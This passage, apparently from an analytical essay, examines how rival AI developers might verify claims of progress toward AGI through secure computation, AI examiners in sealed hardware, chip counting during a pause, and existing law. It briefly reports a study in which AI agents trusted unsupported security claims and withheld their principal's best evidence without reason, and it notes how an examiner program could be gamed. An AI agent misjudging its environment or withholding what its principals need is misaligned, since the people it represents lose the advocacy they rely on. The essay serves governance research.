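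If the threshold is public, like the 50 percent in the Charter's example, a rival does not need secure computation to compare its own estimate with it. Secure computation is still useful when several people have secrets. Seven forecasters could find out whether their median was above 50 percent without any of them revealing an estimate that might displease an employer. Two developers could also find out which had the better log-perplexity, or whether their scores were within 0.02 of each other, a gap small enough to be dangerous in the race models.

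The method hides the inputs but can't verify them. A rival that believes its chance is 45 percent can enter 60 instead. The companies could require the number to match the rival's sealed forecast, but the rival might have lied in that forecast too. They could accept only test scores digitally signed by an outside evaluator, but then the result would be only as reliable as the evaluator.

### An examiner inside sealed hardware

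A human examiner who sees the evidence can judge whether an estimate is reasonable, but can't forget the trade secrets afterwards. A company could instead give its records to a computer program that checks the estimate and then deletes them. The program can run in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that hides programs and data even from the computer's owner. The hardware can also certify which program is running, a procedure called remote attestation, so before handing over its records, the company can check that the program will delete them.

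*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies this to inventors looking for investors. Suppose an invention is worth 100 with an investor's help and 40 without. The inventor has to reveal it to attract the investor, who could then copy it without paying, so the inventor keeps it secret. In the paper's scheme, each side sends an AI agent into the secure hardware to negotiate. The program releases the invention and the payment together if the agents agree, and deletes everything if they don't. In this example, the model's predicted deal gives the inventor 70 and the investor 30.

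The leading project faces the same problem as the inventor, because OpenAI could study its results and then decline to help. A similar scheme for the Charter clause would load the project's training records into secure hardware, have an AI system estimate the chance of success, and reveal only whether the estimate was above 50 percent.

Secure hardware does get hacked, however. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among several hardware providers, so that at least *k* of them would have to collude to steal it. If each break-in has a probability *p* of detection, and a provider pays a penalty *C* when the theft comes to light, their formula implies that stealing doesn't pay as long as the secret is worth no more than

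*k* × *C* × (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ) / (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With three providers, a 50 percent chance of detection and a $100 million penalty, the limit is $2.1 billion. A method for building AGI might be worth far more. Five providers raise the limit to $15.5 billion, but only if their chances of detection are independent, which they might not be if all five used chips with the same flaw. A foreign intelligence service also might not care about the penalty.

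These are theoretical results. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested how AI agents behave when there is evidence that their surroundings are secure. They had ten models play an inventor's agent, with ten inventions, in a total of 2,000 runs. Another model scored how much of the invention each agent gave away, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

| Evidence about the environment | Average disclosure |
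|---|---|
| A statement that it isn't secure | 0.30 |
| A statement that it is secure | 0.45 |
| The same statement, and a check that passes | 0.47 |
| The same statement, and a check that fails | 0.09 |

All ten models disclosed less when the check failed. When it passed, seven disclosed more than they had on the bare statement and three disclosed less. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.53. The models also relied too readily on unsupported claims of security, which raised average disclosure by almost half. Bottazzi and Park used a simulated check instead of real secure hardware, and newer models may behave differently. A project that sent an AI agent to present its case might still find that the agent had withheld the best evidence for no good reason. Giving the examiner a fixed list of records would be safer than a negotiation between agents.

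The hardware part is further along. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) lists a Microsoft service that runs AI models in protected hardware, along with similar efforts at OpenAI and Anthropic. These protect users' data from the company running the model. In the paper's design, an AI agent that has to pass some of that data to an outside service must first declare the disclosure in a ledger, which runs in a separate secure environment. An examiner of AGI projects could use such a ledger to record any question it sent outside and how many times the project had run the examiner.

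None of these three works tests whether an AI examiner can estimate a developer's chance of building AGI. Secure hardware wouldn't improve the examiner's judgement or stop the project from choosing which records to submit. The project will also want to read the examiner's program to make sure that nothing leaks, but a project with a copy can test its submission on the program beforehand, as it could with any fixed AI forecaster. The parties could let an independent security firm inspect the program instead.

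Deleting everything also prevents anyone from finding out later why the examiner was wrong. Before the examination, the project could publish a cryptographic hash of the records and keep a locked copy for a later review. Human examiners avoid some of these problems. METR's staff could ask Anthropic's engineers follow-up questions and explain their conclusions in public.

### What counting chips can show

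A company can hide a training result more easily than it can hide a large data centre. Inspectors who knew how many chips a project had, and how long it had run them, could estimate the biggest model it could have trained. Their estimate would expose some exaggerated claims.

Counting chips would reveal much less about the chance of success, because companies keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused Anthropic's recent acceleration, so an inspector who only counted chips would probably have missed it. thezvi quotes Tenobrus, a METR employee speaking for himself, as saying that much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

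Monitoring computing power is better suited to checking that somebody has stopped. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, which examines a pause between two countries, suggests that even this may work only for a limited time. Each country promises to stop improving its AI but keeps installing chips. The follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly broke the pause on the first day. Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower makes most of its progress, 81 percent at first, by learning what the leader has done, and it has less left to learn as the gap closes.

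Computing power doubles every six months throughout the pause, so the later a country starts cheating, the faster it catches up and the less time the other has to notice and respond. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both respect the pause, 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't find out in time, and 1.0 if the other does and the race resumes. If *q* is the chance that the other finds out in time, cheating has an expected payoff of 1.0*q* + 3.2(1 − *q*). This is no better than 2.5 when *q* is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent.

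With less time, inspectors need to work harder to achieve that 32 percent. Each country gains 1.5 more from the pause than from racing, so it won't pay more than 1.5 for monitoring.

| Months into the pause | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Cost to each country of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
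| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 after 18.9 months, after which the two countries can't sustain the agreement voluntarily. Halving the cost of monitoring lets the agreement last 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unsustainable from the start. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, the pause becomes more valuable and can last 25.5 months. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months even at the start, which is too fast for any agreement at the original cost.

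These numbers come from a scenario and aren't a forecast of how long a real pause would last. Gan took the six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and chose the payoffs and monitoring costs himself. He also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. With the scenario's own, higher risks of catastrophe, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. If monitoring is just good enough to deter cheating, a country that cheats anyway still has a 68 percent chance of succeeding.

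The mechanism could still apply to companies. If OpenAI stopped its research under the Charter clause but kept buying chips, it could restart a little faster every month, so the leading project would need OpenAI to be inspected more and more often. OpenAI's promise to assist could help, because computers it has lent to the leading project can't run a secret OpenAI programme.

### What the law requires and restricts

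The laws aimed at frontier developers mostly address harm, not whether a developer will succeed in building AGI. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They must also regularly summarize for the state how they assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI. A company could do all of this without estimating when it will build AGI. New York's RAISE Act has a similar focus.

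The European Union comes closer. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will pass a certain amount of training compute. Developers who follow a voluntary code of practice from 2025 also estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have built so far, and they can give the estimate as a probability distribution. A regulator can see this forecast, but it is about dangerous abilities. A model could reach a higher tier, for example in computer security, while its developer was still far from AGI.

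Whistleblowers could expose a false estimate that examiners had missed, if they were protected. California's act protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the public or a violation of the act. An engineer who revealed that a company had sealed a forecast of 49 percent while believing the chance was 62 percent might not qualify, because a misleading forecast of success is not obviously a danger or a violation. The parties to an agreement could cover such cases by promising not to punish staff who report false estimates to the examiner.

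Securities law could apply directly to a forecast of success, because investors would want to know about a high chance of building AGI. Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus for its share offering that it had met its threshold for AI-driven acceleration. But the same law can discourage disclosure. Section 11 of the Securities Act lets investors sue over false statements and important omissions in the official documents for a share offering. The commentator thezvi worries that if Anthropic published its log-perplexity now, people would ask why the figure hadn't been in the prospectus and challenge every choice behind it. This is a commentator's reading, not a court's, but the same worry would apply to a sealed forecast. A company with a written estimate of 62 percent would have to ask its lawyers whether investors were entitled to see it, and the lawyers might advise against writing such estimates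 down.

Competition law is a more basic obstacle, because the Charter clause is a promise to stop competing. A company can usually decide on its own to leave a market, but agreeing with a rival that it will leave may be illegal in the United States and the EU. The Charter's case-by-case agreements would be agreements of this kind. Exchanging private forecasts about unreleased systems could also draw scrutiny from competition regulators, since competitors can use such information to coordinate.

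In September 2026 Altman said that companies didn't need to wait for "an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before reassuring the public, the Free Press Journal reported. He was discussing measures such as independent auditors, which don't require any company to stop competing, so his remark doesn't settle whether OpenAI could lawfully honour the clause. If an examiner gave the companies only a verdict, they would exchange less sensitive information, but OpenAI would still be agreeing with a competitor to withdraw. The two companies would need to ask the competition authorities about this when they drafted the agreement, because a review that began after the clause was triggered could use up much of the two years.
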